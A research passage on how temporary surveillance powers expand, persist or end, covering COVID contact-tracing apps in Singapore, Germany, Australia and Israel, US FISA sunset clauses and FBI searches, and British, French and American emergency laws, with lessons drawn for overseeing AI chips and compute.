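Singapore's government admitted its error within days in the Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Upcoming Legislative Provisions For Usage Of Data From Digital Contact Tracing Solutions* (2021). In February it hurried a law through parliament that limited police use of the data to seven categories of serious crime, including murder, terrorism, kidnapping and rape. The law overrode any other statute, and officials who misused the data faced up to two years in prison, according to the ministry's *Amendments In Covid-19 (Temporary Measures) Act* (2021).

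Some members of parliament wanted to add molestation and crimes against vulnerable people to the list of offences for which police could use the data. Tan (2021) told them in *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill* that the government agreed the data would help solve such crimes but would not add them. The law therefore gave the police an exception and stopped it from growing. Its main weakness was that the police approved their own requests without going to a judge.

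By then the police had asked for TraceTogether data once, after a murder in May 2020, and got nothing useful because the suspect had not installed the app. That is little use of a power that covered any criminal investigation, in a country where 78% of residents took part in TraceTogether. Tan's count ends when the new law took effect, so it cannot show whether the law made a difference.

The disclosure did not visibly reduce participation, which the government put at more than 80% by 1 February. But this figure counts everyone who had downloaded the app or collected a Bluetooth token that did the same job, so it would not fall if people deleted the app or left the token at home.

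In early 2023 the health ministry stopped collecting TraceTogether data and deleted the identifiable records it held, but it retained people's registration details and kept the system ready in case a more dangerous variant emerged, according to gov.sg's *Exiting the Acute Phase of Pandemic*. About a year later the government dismantled the system and deleted the registrations too. The one exception is the data from the murder case, which police will keep indefinitely in case someone challenges the conviction, according to *Discontinuation of TraceTogether and SafeEntry* (2024).

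Governments rarely dismantle monitoring systems. Here the law helped by requiring officials to stop collecting data and delete existing records once a minister declared the system unnecessary. But parliament soon repealed the limits on police use as well. In *Speech by Mr Ong Ye Kung, Minister for Health*, Ong (2024) argued that the limits would be obsolete by the next pandemic and that the government would return with new legislation "if necessary". The *Infectious Diseases (Amendment) Act 2024 (Commencement) Notification 2024* (Singapore Ministry of Health, 2024) brought the repeal into force on 9 April 2024. Unless parliament passes new limits in time, police could presumably demand data from the next tracing app under the same code that Balakrishnan forgot.

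### Germany's two systems

Germany had a decentralised national app, the Corona-Warn-App, and many of its states also paid for Luca, a private check-in app. According to an official reply published by FragDenStaat (2021), the Corona-Warn-App collected no personal contact details, so health offices could not use it to trace anyone, whereas Luca was connected directly to their software.

Luca had a technical protection and a legal one. The venue held the check-in records but could not read them, according to the Science Media Center's *Luca-App*, and decrypting them required the consent of both the venue and the health office. This is a simple form of the split keys in AI proposals. A federal law of November 2020 prohibited using contact data for anything except tracing.

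The safeguards on contact-tracing data failed in Mainz, Germany. On 29 November 2021 a man fell after leaving a restaurant, and he later died. Police looking for witnesses asked the health office for the guests' details. *Germany's Covid tracing app data used illegally by police* (Murphy, 2022) reports that the office simulated an infection at the restaurant and obtained the data of 21 people, whom the police then contacted. Splitting access between two parties offers little protection if one can trick the other into consenting.

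The state's data protection commissioner called the prosecutors' use of Luca app contact data inadmissible and said the authorities involved had admitted this (LfDI Rheinland-Pfalz, *Nach Erhebung und Nutzung von Kontaktdaten aus der LUCA-App durch die Staatsanwaltschaft*, 2022). Two months later, the chief prosecutor's office in Koblenz reviewed the files and concluded that the access had been lawful. Its reasons in the Mainz case stayed confidential. In three other cases involving paper contact lists, it weighed people's privacy against the seriousness of the crime (Ministerium der Justiz Rheinland-Pfalz, *Sitzung des Rechtsausschusses des Landtags Rheinland-Pfalz am 24. März 2022*, 2022).

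The disagreement is surprising because the law seems clear. Secorvo (2022), a German security consultancy, quotes the law's ban on passing the data on or using them for other purposes. But unlike the lorry toll law, the quoted sentence does not expressly forbid seizure under other laws, which may have left prosecutors room to balance the two interests.

Mainz was the only Luca case the prosecutors found in Rhineland-Palatinate. The other cases they reviewed there involved paper forms and ranged from attempted killings to a sexual insult directed at a waitress. Prosecutors dropped the insult case because they considered the contact details unusable. Nationwide, police and prosecutors used paper lists or Luca data in more than 100 cases, according to a count by the broadcaster ZDF that Secorvo cites. DW's *German police under fire for misuse of COVID app* (2022) reports that Luca's makers said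 they often received police requests and routinely refused them. If so, Luca's encryption and the company's refusals probably blocked some uses that paper lists would have allowed.

The Mainz police could not have found their witnesses through the Corona-Warn-App. The Apple and Google system it used does not track locations (9to5Mac, 2022). The app's server held neither names nor a record of who had met whom, so its operators could not have produced a list of contacts even under a court order.

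### An Australian statute and a premier's promise

Australia launched COVIDSafe, a centralised app, on 27 April 2020, and parliament passed privacy rules for it within three weeks. According to The CyberWire's summary, the rules made it illegal to use the data for anything but contact tracing. Users had to consent before uploading their contacts, according to the OAIC, the national privacy regulator.

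The Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security checked whether six intelligence agencies obeyed the ban on using COVIDSafe data. They had collected some of the data "incidentally" in the app's first six months, for example while carrying out warrants for other information, according to iTnews' *COVIDSafe data 'incidentally' collected by intelligence agencies in first six months*. The inspector found no evidence that anyone had decrypted or used it. The OAIC reports that a later review, covering the six months to May 2022, reached the same conclusion. The inspector was independent and could look inside the agencies, which makes the finding more credible. But a ban on use cannot stop agencies from copying the data along with everything else on a phone.

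Western Australia relied on a promise to protect the data collected by SafeWA, its check-in app. When the app launched in November 2020, Premier Mark McGowan wrote that only authorised contact tracers could see the data, according to the Australian Privacy Foundation's *Police debacle leaves the McGowan government battling to rebuild public trust* (2021). The Bay Post reports that police nevertheless obtained check-in records twice, to find witnesses to the murder of a motorcycle gang member in December and to a stabbing in March.

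The government knew by April 2021 that police were accessing the check-in data and asked them to stop. The police refused, and their commissioner told Premier McGowan that officers could lawfully access any information unless a law expressly said otherwise, according to iTnews' *WA Police refused request to stop accessing Covid check-in app data*. McGowan could not keep the promise to limit the data to contact tracing without legislation, and the public learned of the police access in June, when the government introduced a bill to impose that limit.

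These two Australian systems suggest that a statute restrains police better than a promise does. However, police may have left COVIDSafe alone partly because it contained much less that they could use. It recorded encounters but not locations, and few people ever uploaded their logs. When the federal government closed it in August 2022, the health minister said it had found only two infected people whom human tracers had missed.

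### Israel's counter-terrorism tool

Israel's domestic security agency, the Shin Bet, could already locate mobile phones, an ability previously known mostly as a way to find wanted Palestinian militants, according to the Lincoln Daily News (2021). In March 2020 the cabinet bypassed parliament and let the agency trace infected people, the Taipei Times (2020) reports. The system required no app, and people could not opt out. It compared a patient's location history with other phones nearby, and people whose phones matched received a text message ordering them into quarantine. The first messages went out within days.

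Here function creep went in the opposite direction, from security to public health. It followed three of the routes set out earlier, as the system gained a new purpose, a much wider set of targets and a new user, the health ministry. The speed of the change is a reason to have general-purpose equipment in an emergency, but it also shows how little time the public has to object when a government redirects a working system.

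On 19 March the Supreme Court of Israel, in *Ben Meir v. Prime Minister* (2020), forbade the tracking unless parliament oversaw it. On 26 April it ruled that the tracking could continue only if parliament passed a law authorising it. Chachko (2020), in *The Israeli Supreme Court Checks COVID-19 Electronic Surveillance*, found it remarkable that the court was willing to risk stopping an important safety programme during an emergency. The court also required a special procedure for infected journalists (Library of Congress, 2020).

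Parliament passed a law that summer, and the tracking resumed. In March 2021 the court gave the government two weeks to limit it to patients who refused to cooperate with human investigators. In a passage quoted by Ynetnews, the judges wrote that tracking for so long was no longer an unusual, short-term event. The government had promised much the same restriction the previous December. By then it was using the tool for about 10% of tracing, down from 40–60%, because human investigators had become more effective, according to The Jerusalem Post. The ruling therefore put a legal limit on a practice that was already declining. Even so, the government brought the tracking back for a few days that November, when the Omicron variant appeared.

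### Comparing the designs

Germany offers the best comparison because both systems operated under the same police, courts and pandemic. Legal culture therefore cannot explain why Luca yielded 21 witnesses and the Corona-Warn-App none. But Luca also collected different information, including names and places, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of collecting it from the effect of storing records centrally. Comparing a centralised and a decentralised Bluetooth app in the same country would be fairer, but no country discussed here had both.

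Singapore and Germany both used Bluetooth apps, but differed in legal culture and uptake. Singapore's law gave police broad access to data of any kind, and its minister defended that power even while apologising for the mistake. But regardless of culture or uptake, the German app's operators would have had no list of contacts to give, even if a more aggressive police force had asked more often.

Legal culture may not have determined the choice of design either. TraceTogether worked badly on iPhones because Apple's software suspended Bluetooth scanning when the app was in the background, and Balakrishnan told parliament in June 2020 that repeated talks with Apple had not solved this. Apple and Google reserved reliable background scanning for apps that used their decentralised system. Germany switched from a planned centralised app to a decentralised one in April 2020, after Apple refused to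 make an exception. The two companies thus limited what governments could collect, and the few companies that make advanced AI chips might be able to do the same.

Police are known to have asked for TraceTogether data once in the first year and for SafeWA data twice. These numbers are small compared with the growth in secret searches under the PATRIOT Act, but the tracing systems lasted only a few years, and police could already get location records from phone companies. This short record is weak evidence about a chip registry that might run for decades.

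### What health authorities gave up

The decentralised design protected privacy by withholding information that health authorities wanted. Singapore had considered Apple and Google's system and rejected it. In *Minister for Foreign Affairs Dr Vivian Balakrishnan's Skype Interview* (2020), published by Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Balakrishnan explained that human tracers needed to know how, when, where and from whom a person had caught the virus so that they could follow chains of transmission to carriers without symptoms. The government says that TraceTogether and its other digital tools together cut the average tracing time from four days to less than one and a half.

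Other authorities got much less from their detailed records. The health office in Rostock, Germany, had used Luca data in five of about 4,800 infection cases, according to Gesundheitsamt Rostock (2021). In Israel, phone tracking alone accounted for 7% of detected infections as of December 2020. Contact lists are useful only if somebody has time to call the people on them. When Omicron overwhelmed Berlin's health offices, the city stopped trying to trace every contact, let its Luca contract lapse and recommended the Corona-Warn-App, according to a government answer published by the Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin. That app was decentralised and needed no tracers, so it could keep warning people.

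The AI equivalent would be a chip that checks for danger locally and warns only its owner. That could work for a company that doesn't know its model is misbehaving, because the company, like Ben, has good reason to act on the warning. It would fail against someone who trains a dangerous model on purpose and ignores the alert. An agency trying to find that person needs information sent off-site, and once the agency has it, other officials can ask for it.

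## Expiry dates on American surveillance powers

A sunset clause could limit how long an agency may collect such information, and the United States Congress has put sunset clauses on two surveillance powers. Section 215 of the PATRIOT Act let the government demand business records, and section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) let it collect foreigners' messages from American companies. Section 215 expired in March 2020 and section 702 in June 2026, but the government kept using both.

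| Power | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Section 215 | 31 December 2005 | Two short extensions, then renewal in March 2006 |
| Section 215 | 31 December 2009 | Short extension, then a one-year renewal |
| Section 215 | 28 February 2011 | Three-month extension |
| Section 215 | 27 May 2011 | Four-year renewal |
| Section 215 | 1 June 2015 | Two-day lapse, then renewal with a ban on bulk collection |
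| Section 215 | 15 December 2019 | Three-month extension |
| Section 215 | 15 March 2020 | Expired, except for older investigations and offences |
| Forerunner of section 702 | 16 February 2008 | Lapsed, and section 702 replaced it in July |
| Section 702 | 31 December 2012 | Five-year renewal |
| Section 702 | 31 December 2017 | Short extension, then a six-year renewal |
| Section 702 | 31 December 2023 | Extension to April 2024, attached to the defence bill |
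| Section 702 | 19 April 2024 | Two-year renewal with new limits and some new powers |
| Section 702 | 20 April 2026 | Extension to 30 April |
| Section 702 | 30 April 2026 | Extension to 12 June |
| Section 702 | 12 June 2026 | Lapsed, but collection continues under existing court orders |

Congress let a power lapse at four of these 15 deadlines, and only the lapse of 2015 interrupted collection at once.

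### Section 215 and the phone records

Section 215 widened a 1998 provision that covered only a few kinds of business, such as hotels and car-rental firms. After 2001 the FBI could ask the FISA court, which sits in secret, for an order to hand over "any tangible thing" relevant to an investigation of terrorism or espionage. In May 2006 the court secretly accepted that Americans' phone records in bulk were relevant, because nobody could know beforehand which of them would reveal a terrorist's contacts. Phone companies then sent the National Security Agency (NSA) daily lists of who had called whom, when and for how long, though most readers of the law would have imagined an order for one suspect's records.

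Three deadlines passed while the public did not know about this interpretation. In May 2011 Senator Ron Wyden, who knew about it but could not reveal it, warned that Americans would be stunned and angry when they found out how the government read the law. Congress renewed section 215 for four years.

The next deadline went differently because the programme was no longer secret. In June 2013 the Guardian published one of the court's orders, which Edward Snowden had leaked. An independent federal board reported in January 2014 that it had found no terrorism investigation in which the bulk records made a concrete difference to the outcome. On 7 May 2015 an appeals court ruled that section 215 had never authorised the programme.

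Section 215 and the court's last order for phone records both expired on 1 June 2015, and the NSA stopped collecting the records in bulk. On 2 June Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which banned bulk collection under section 215 and restored the rest of the power until December 2019. Because the act allowed six months for the change, the court let the NSA resume bulk collection at the end of June. The collection ended in November.

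Under the successor programme, phone companies kept the records. The NSA could request the records of a number linked to terrorism and of other numbers up to two steps away in its chain of contacts. Two steps can take in many people, and in 2018 the agency collected about 434 million records, including duplicates, from orders against 11 targets. That year it also discovered that companies had sent it records it had no right to receive, and it began deleting everything it had acquired under the programme. The NSA suspended its use of the power in August 2019, according to the *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.

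The NSA gave up the successor programme before its expiry date, so the deadline did not directly end it. The oversight board later estimated that the programme had cost about $100 million and found that it had given the FBI new information only twice. The Trump administration nevertheless asked Congress for permanent authority to restart it.

### Records orders after the 2020 expiry

Congress could not agree on another renewal, and section 215 expired on 15 March 2020. But a grandfathering clause keeps the broad power available for any investigation or offence that began before that date. For example, the FBI could still ask the court for a shop's security video of a suspect if the suspected offence took place in 2019. New investigations of later offences have to use the narrow 1998 version.

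The FISA court issued six orders for business records in 2023, eight in 2024 and three in 2025, compared with several dozen a year before the expiry. ODNI has identified none under the 1998 version, so all of them relied on the clause. The expiry seems to have greatly reduced how often the government uses the power, though the number of orders is a poor measure of how many people they affect. The six orders in 2023 collected about 5,400 phone numbers, email addresses and similar identifiers, while the three in 2025 collected about 268,000.

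This clause has no end date. An investigation of a terrorist group or a foreign spy service can stay open for decades, and the FBI can seek new orders for as long as it does. The FBI can also get some of the same records without a judge's approval by issuing national security letters for phone, bank or credit records. It sent about 8,900 to 11,200 of these letters a year from 2023 to 2025, and may now use them for some of the requests it would once have made under section 215.

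### How section 702 outlived its deadline

Each year under Section 702, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence submit certifications to the FISA court, each describing a category of intelligence they want, such as information on terrorism. They also submit rules for choosing targets and handling the data. If the court approves, the government can send directives to American phone, email and cloud companies for up to a year. No judge approves the individual targets, who must be foreigners believed to be abroad. There were about 350,000 targets in 2025, up 30% in two years.

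The court approved the current certifications on 17 March 2026, about a month before the law was due to expire. When the law lapsed on 12 June, a grandfathering clause kept every existing "order, authorization, or directive" in force until its own expiry date. Collection can therefore continue until 17 March 2027, 278 days after the lapse. Because a certification covers a category rather than a list of names, the agencies can presumably keep adding targets until then.

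The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains why a company would probably fail if it refused to cooperate after the law ended. The clause also preserves companies' protection from lawsuits, and the court can still hold a company in contempt if it ignores an order to comply.

The court had faced a similar question in 2008. Yahoo had refused to obey directives under the Protect America Act, a temporary predecessor of section 702, and the act lapsed in February while the case was pending. The judge decided that the act's transition clause had preserved both the directives and the court's authority to enforce them. He ordered Yahoo to comply in April, during the gap between the two laws. A higher court upheld the decision that August without discussing whether the lapse mattered.

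Baratta (2026) pointed out in *Pulte or Not, the Surveillance State Won't Stop* that the surveillance would continue for most of a year after the June deadline even if the powers lapsed, although politicians on both sides had talked as if it were about to stop. This reduces the pressure on both sides, because neither supporters nor opponents can use the lapse to show whether the country can manage without the programme's intelligence.

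If Congress does not renew the law by 17 March 2027, the Congressional Research Service expects the government to need a separate court order for most targets, with evidence that each is a foreign power or its agent. Obtaining 350,000 such orders would be impossible in practice, since the court's individual orders covered only about 600 targets in 2025. The section 702 deadline could therefore still end most of the collection, nine months late. However, two Senate committee chairmen have asked Secretary of State Marco Rubio to prepare for the gap, if necessary by having an executive order drafted to authorise the surveillance.

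### Renewal and the defence bill

The failure to renew had as much to do with a political appointment as with privacy. The House passed a renewal bill by 235 votes to 191 on 29 April, according to a statement by Himes (2026), the senior Democrat on its intelligence committee. The House and Senate did not reach an agreement, and the next day Congress passed a second short extension. Democratic support then collapsed after President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a mortgage official with no relevant national security experience, to run the intelligence office temporarily.

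Seven Republican senators also voted against an extension in early June (Knox, 2026, *Seven Republicans vote against FISA extension after bipartisan plan blows up*). On 11 June the House rejected a plain three-week extension. Speaker Mike Johnson blamed 199 Democrats for the defeat, CT Mirror reports. House Democratic leaders objected to Pulte and demanded significant reforms (Jeffries, Clark and colleagues, 2026, *Statement from House Democratic Leadership and Ranking Members Himes and Raskin*).

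Supporters now want to attach a renewal to the annual defence bill, as other legislators are trying to do with the chip-tracking act. Senator Mike Rounds described the plan to Politico, according to *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026). Democrats won both houses in November and take over in January. Himes supports renewal before then, and expects the next Congress to pass "a very different 702". Wyden will oppose any renewal this year that lacks major reforms, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026).

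The intelligence chiefs and the Attorney General have told Congress that delay endangers lives. More than 25 civil society groups wrote on 12 November to oppose using the defence bill. They want a court order to be required before anyone searches Americans' messages. Negotiators had not settled the question by 18 November, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), an article on the news site anoni.net. The bill's final text was still pending on 4 December.

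### The FBI's searches for Americans' data

Section 702 targets only foreigners, but when a target writes to someone in Chicago, the government collects that message too. The FBI can then search its share of the data for an American's name or email address without a warrant. A court opinion released in May 2023 showed that staff had strayed from foreign intelligence by searching for 133 people arrested during the protests over George Floyd's killing and more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

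The number of searches has since fallen dramatically.

| Year to 30 November | Search terms for Americans | Change | New rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 119,383 | | Internal rules from mid-2021 in force |
| 2023 | 57,094 | −52% | Stricter internal rules from June 2023 |
| 2024 | 5,518 | −90% | Statutory limits from 20 April 2024 |
| 2025 | 7,413 | +34% | Statutory limits in force all year |

The last three figures appear in ODNI's report. The figure for 2022 comes from the FBI statistics that *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* cites, and it agrees with the "nearly 120,000" in the Associated Press's *Report finds big drop in FBI’s use of intelligence database* (2025).

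The FBI changed its counting method when it reported the 2022 figure. It had previously counted repeated searches, so an email address that three agents looked up could count three times. It now counts each term once a year, as the CIA does. The old method gave a 2022 total of about 204,000. Comparing the 3.4 million searches the FBI first reported for 2021 with the 5,518 for 2024 therefore exaggerates the fall, but the four figures in the table are comparable.

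The FBI counts its searches for Americans by search term, not by person. An American with a passport number and three email addresses can account for four terms. FBI staff can also run many terms as a batch. If one term in a batch of 50 concerns an American, the FBI counts all 50 as searches for Americans.

The internal rules began with a software change in mid-2021. Searches of FBI databases had included section 702 data by default, and users now had to opt in. The FBI also began to require a lawyer's approval for large batches of searches. In June 2023 it extended this requirement to all batches and introduced tougher penalties for careless searches. Meanwhile, Justice Department auditors checked samples of searches at FBI offices.

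The 2024 law turned several of these rules into statute, so a future FBI director cannot withdraw them. It requires FBI staff to give a written reason and get a supervisor's or lawyer's approval before searching for an American. The Justice Department must audit every such search within 180 days. The law also bans searches meant only to find evidence of a crime, except to prevent serious harm or to meet legal duties to preserve and disclose evidence in court cases.

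ODNI attributes the lower numbers largely to technical and policy controls, and to "individual caution" among staff applying the reforms. Jim Jordan, chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, said the 2024 reforms had "made a huge difference", according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). The Record reports that Himes credits administrative protections.

The dates favour Himes's explanation. The 2024 law took effect 141 days into the counting year. If the FBI had kept searching at the previous year's rate until then, it would already have used

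57,094 × 141 ÷ 365 ≈ 22,000 terms,

four times the total for the whole year. Even if all 5,518 searches took place before the law, the rate had by then fallen by three quarters. A few huge batches could have inflated the 2023 figure, but otherwise most of the decline came before the statute, as it seems to have done with British councils.

The deadline may still have contributed to the decline. Section 702 was due to expire at the end of 2023, and the FBI needed votes from legislators angry about improper searches, so it had a strong reason to show that its own rules were working. But the FISA court had also criticised the searches for years, and the figures cannot separate the court's influence from that of Congress.

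The number of terms that the CIA, the NSA and the National Counterterrorism Center used to search message content rose from 3,755 in 2023 to 7,845 in 2024. A general loss of interest in Americans' data is therefore a poor explanation for the decrease in FBI searches. The other agencies' increase was less than a tenth of the FBI's decrease, so they could not have taken over most of its searches. Some FBI searches may have gone uncounted, because Justice Department reviewers found in 2024 that a filter in one FBI tool let staff pick out particular people's messages without the system recording a search.

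The FBI gave Congress no reason for the increase in 2025, according to The Record. ODNI calls the increase slight, although it was about a third. Up to half of it may have a harmless explanation. Searches to meet duties in court cases, such as finding evidence that could help a defendant, rose from 113 to 1,081, though this count includes duplicates.

### What the deadlines changed

On a sceptical reading, expiry dates frighten legislators more than they restrain agencies. The advocacy group Restore the Fourth argues in *Letting FISA 702 Lapse Will Not "Place Our National Security In Peril"* that warnings of danger before each deadline have often panicked Congress into renewing the law and postponing reform. The three renewals of section 215 between 2009 and 2011 fit this description. So does the use of the defence bill in 2023, since few legislators will vote down a military budget over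 one surveillance power.

Deadlines can also help those who want more surveillance. When Congress renewed section 702 in 2024, it expanded the definition of foreign intelligence to cover international drug trafficking and widened the range of companies that must help. The FISA court rejected the government's first drug certification in February 2025 because its rules for handling Americans' information were too loose, and approved an amended version in April. Of the four routes set out earlier, the drug provision is an example of a new purpose, which Congress added openly during a renewal meant to restrain the programme.

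The more favourable reading is that a deadline forces a vote. Supporters of a power then have to find a majority to keep it, rather than opponents having to find one to change it. Congress used the 2015 deadline to ban bulk collection and the 2024 deadline to restrict the FBI. An amendment to require warrants for searches of Americans' data failed in the House in 2024 on a tied vote, 212 to 212, according to Connecticut Public (2026). By contrast, the use of secret searches under section 213, which has no expiry date, grew for two decades while Congress left the rules unchanged.

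Both readings fit parts of the record, and the difference between 2011 and 2015 suggests when each applies. The same power came up for renewal both times, but the public knew what the government was doing with it only in 2015. Section 702 also came up for renewal in 2012, before Snowden's disclosures, and Congress extended it for five years without reforms. A deadline seems useful mainly when legislators have embarrassing facts to discuss, which makes published statistics and court opinions almost as important as the date.

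A deadline also gives legislators a chance to demand such facts. In April 2026 Wyden let the second short extension through in return for a letter asking the government to publish the court's March decision, according to The Washington Times (2026). He got the letter, but the government had not published the decision by early December.

Partial reform can weaken the case for more. Marquis (2025), in *Mum's the Word on FISA Section 702 Reauthorization*, predicted that the success of the 2024 changes might persuade Congress to renew section 702 without further changes. Jordan's statements moved in that direction. He voted for the warrant amendment in 2024 and told Bloomberg Government in *Embattled US Spy Law Up for Renewal Revives Call for Warrants* (2025) that the requirement was important. By April 2026, when asked whether more reforms were necessary, he pointed to those already made.

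### What a clause would need in order to stop a programme

The bulk collection of phone records stopped on 1 June 2015 because the court order and the statute ended on the same day. Congress could make this automatic by providing that no order or directive outlasts the law that authorised it. If the 2024 renewal of section 702 had included this rule, the court could still have approved new certifications in March 2026, but collection would have ended on 12 June.

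If a surveillance power ends abruptly, investigators could lose track of a dangerous person overnight. Congress could allow a short extension for named targets, perhaps 60 days, with a judge's approval for each. This would be much narrower than the two existing clauses. One preserves the whole programme for up to a year, and the other preserves a category of cases indefinitely.

The clause would also have to deal with stored data. The NSA's rules generally allow it to keep messages for five years after the certification they were collected under expires. If those rules continue to apply, the agency could still search messages from the current certifications in March 2032. The clause could require deletion by a fixed date, with an exception for evidence in pending trials. Until then, the limits on searching would have to remain in force after the power to collect ended.

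After a surveillance power expires, agencies can still obtain much the same information through means such as national security letters or purchases from data brokers. To prevent this, the expiry clause would have to forbid the government to collect the same data in bulk under another power, including an executive order. An independent inspector would then have to examine the agency's systems and report publicly that collection had stopped.

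Suppose a law lets an AI agency order cloud companies to report their large customers for a year at a time, and the law expires on 31 December 2030. With a clause like section 702's, an order signed on 30 December would keep the reports coming until the end of 2031. With one like section 215's, the agency could demand new reports for as long as an investigation opened before the law expired stayed open. Even a stricter clause would leave the reporting software on the companies' servers unless it also required them to remove it. A later Congress could also extend the law before it expired by adding a sentence to a defence bill.

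## Emergency laws: which ended, which became permanent, and whether haste made them worse

The United States tends to extend temporary surveillance powers by attaching them to defence bills, but other countries have kept temporary laws in force in other ways. Britain renewed one for 26 years and then made most of it permanent.

### Britain's temporary terrorism acts

On 21 November 1974, bombs in two Birmingham pubs killed 21 people. The Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act became law eight days later, after the House of Commons had debated it through the night. It let police hold a terrorism suspect for 48 hours, or seven days if the Home Secretary, Roy Jenkins, agreed. He could also ban people from Great Britain without a trial. Jenkins called the powers draconian, and Parliament granted them for six months.

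Parliament replaced Britain's Prevention of Terrorism Act, passed in 1974, with new versions in 1976, 1984 and 1989, and renewed each version every year. Members could accept or reject a renewal order but not amend it, so they could oppose one power only by voting against all of them. Labour had introduced the law in government, but in opposition it voted against renewal for more than a decade and lost every time. According to *Suspect Community* (1993) by the sociologist Paddy Hillyard, police detained about 7,000 people under the acts up to 1991 and released more than 85% of them without charge.

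The Terrorism Act 2000 ended the yearly renewals by making most of the powers permanent. Some safeguards improved. Longer detention now needed approval from a judge instead of the Home Secretary, and the power to ban people from Great Britain had already lapsed. But the act extended the powers from Irish and, later, international terrorism to violence for any political, religious or ideological cause. Section 44 also gave police the power to search without suspicion.

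Later British expiry dates worked little better. After September 2001, Parliament let the Home Secretary detain foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely without trial, and renewed the power in 2003 and 2004. The power ended in March 2005 because the country's highest court had ruled against it three months earlier. The restrictions that eventually replaced it, on where suspects may live and whom they may meet, had a five-year sunset clause. The Commons renewed them on 31 October 2016 without debate, according to PSA Parliaments' *Sunset Clauses in Anti-Terrorism Laws* (2016).

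### France's state of emergency and its Olympic cameras

France declared a state of emergency on the night of 13 November 2015, during attacks in and around Paris that killed 130 people. The government used a 1955 law written for the war in Algeria. The law allowed officials to search homes and confine people to their towns without a judge's approval. Parliament extended the emergency six times, and it lasted until 1 November 2017.

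Officials soon used the powers against people who had nothing to do with terrorism. Before the Paris climate summit in late 2015, the government confined 24 environmental campaigners to their home areas, arguing that the police were too busy to deal with disorderly protests. By May 2017, Amnesty International had counted 155 bans on public assemblies under the emergency and 639 orders that kept individuals away from protests, mostly protests against a labour law.

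Two days before the emergency ended, a new security law put milder versions of four emergency powers into ordinary law. Officials could still search a home to prevent terrorism, for example, but now needed a judge's approval. These powers were due to expire at the end of 2020. Parliament extended them by seven months and then, in July 2021, made them permanent.

The new rule requiring judges to approve searches seems to have reduced their number. Police carried out more than 4,400 searches during the emergency, about 3,400 of them in the first three and a half months. Over the remaining 20 months they averaged about 50 a month. Under the new law they carried out a few hundred in three years, or roughly ten a month. The approval rule can't explain the whole drop, because the new law also limited searches to terrorism and police had already searched the most obvious addresses.

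In May 2023, ahead of the 2024 Paris Olympics, France passed another temporary law. It let police and transport companies test software that analyses camera footage for eight kinds of incident, such as an abandoned bag, a fire or a dangerously dense crowd, but banned facial recognition. Ministers had presented the trial as preparation for the Games, but it covered any large sporting, leisure or cultural event and ran until 31 March 2025, almost seven months after the Paralympics ended.

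An official evaluation published in January 2025 found that the software performed unevenly. At the national railway company, it raised 270 alerts about abandoned objects, of which 62% were false and only 21 were useful. Parliament still voted to extend the trial to the end of 2027 by amending a transport security bill. The Constitutional Council struck down the extension in April 2025 because it had too little to do with the original bill. The government then wrote the same date into its legislation for the 2030 Winter Olympics. The rule that amendments must relate to the original bill, which Congress lacks for its defence bills, delayed the extension but could not stop the government from introducing it properly.

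France's intelligence agencies began their own trial in 2015, using software that scans communications data for signs of terrorism. Parliament extended the trial twice and made it permanent in 2021. It then let the agencies try the method against foreign interference in 2024, and against drug trafficking and other organised crime in 2025. The end date did little to limit use in either French trial. In this one, Parliament also openly added new purposes once the first had become routine.

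### American emergencies that never end

The United States has a law designed to prevent permanent emergencies. According to Healy, a Senate committee was alarmed in 1976 to find four presidential emergencies in effect, the oldest from 1933. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act. The act lets a president declare an emergency, but the emergency ends after one year unless the president publishes a notice continuing it (Harvard EELP, *One Year of Trump's Energy Emergency in Context and in Court*, 2026).

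EconoTimes' *Somin Urges Congress to Set Tighter Limits on U.S. Emergency Powers* (2026) reports a Brennan Center count of 51 emergencies in force in the United States on 5 November 2026. The oldest dates from 14 November 1979, ten days after Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran. President Trump continued it for another year on 3 November, stating in the White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Iran* (2026) that relations with Iran "have not yet normalized". Zhang's *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row* (2026) quotes the reason given for continuing the September 2001 emergency as "the terrorist threat continues".

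The number 51 overstates the breadth of the problem, because most of these emergencies exist to impose sanctions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law that lets a president freeze assets and block transactions in response to a foreign threat. Healy counted 69 such declarations out of 78. A freeze on the bank accounts of Belarusian officials rarely affects an American household. But some of the other emergencies affect Americans much more directly, and they can give the government varied powers, including, according to The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting*, the power to waive rules on the disposal of garbage at sea.

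Congress could originally end an emergency by a simple majority vote in each house, and the president could not veto the decision. The Supreme Court removed this option in 1983 in *INS v. Chadha*, a case about whether the House could overrule the suspension of a foreign student's deportation. The Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a law, which the president may sign or veto. Congress amended the emergencies act in 1985 to require such a law. If everyone votes, ending an emergency against the president's wishes now takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, up from 218 and 51.

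This difference kept in force the emergency that President Trump declared in February 2019 to pay for a border wall. The House voted 245 to 182 to end it, and the Senate voted 59 to 41. Under the original rule, those votes would have ended it after 27 days. But Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House fell 38 votes short of overriding him.

The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) lists 91 declarations up to June 2026. Congress ended only one, the COVID-19 emergency, in April 2023, with President Biden's signature. Presidents revoked most of the others that have ended, and a few seem to have lapsed because no president continued them, including the one for the 2009 flu pandemic. An emergency over Iranian oil technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the renewal came late, and the president then continued it as though it had not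 lapsed.

Between 1983 and 2001, presidents declared six emergencies to keep export-control regulations in force because Congress had let the law behind them expire. The last of these emergencies was still in effect in August 2025, seven years after Congress passed a permanent replacement for that law. This matters for AI oversight because an emergency declaration can keep regulations in force even when the law behind them has a sunset clause.

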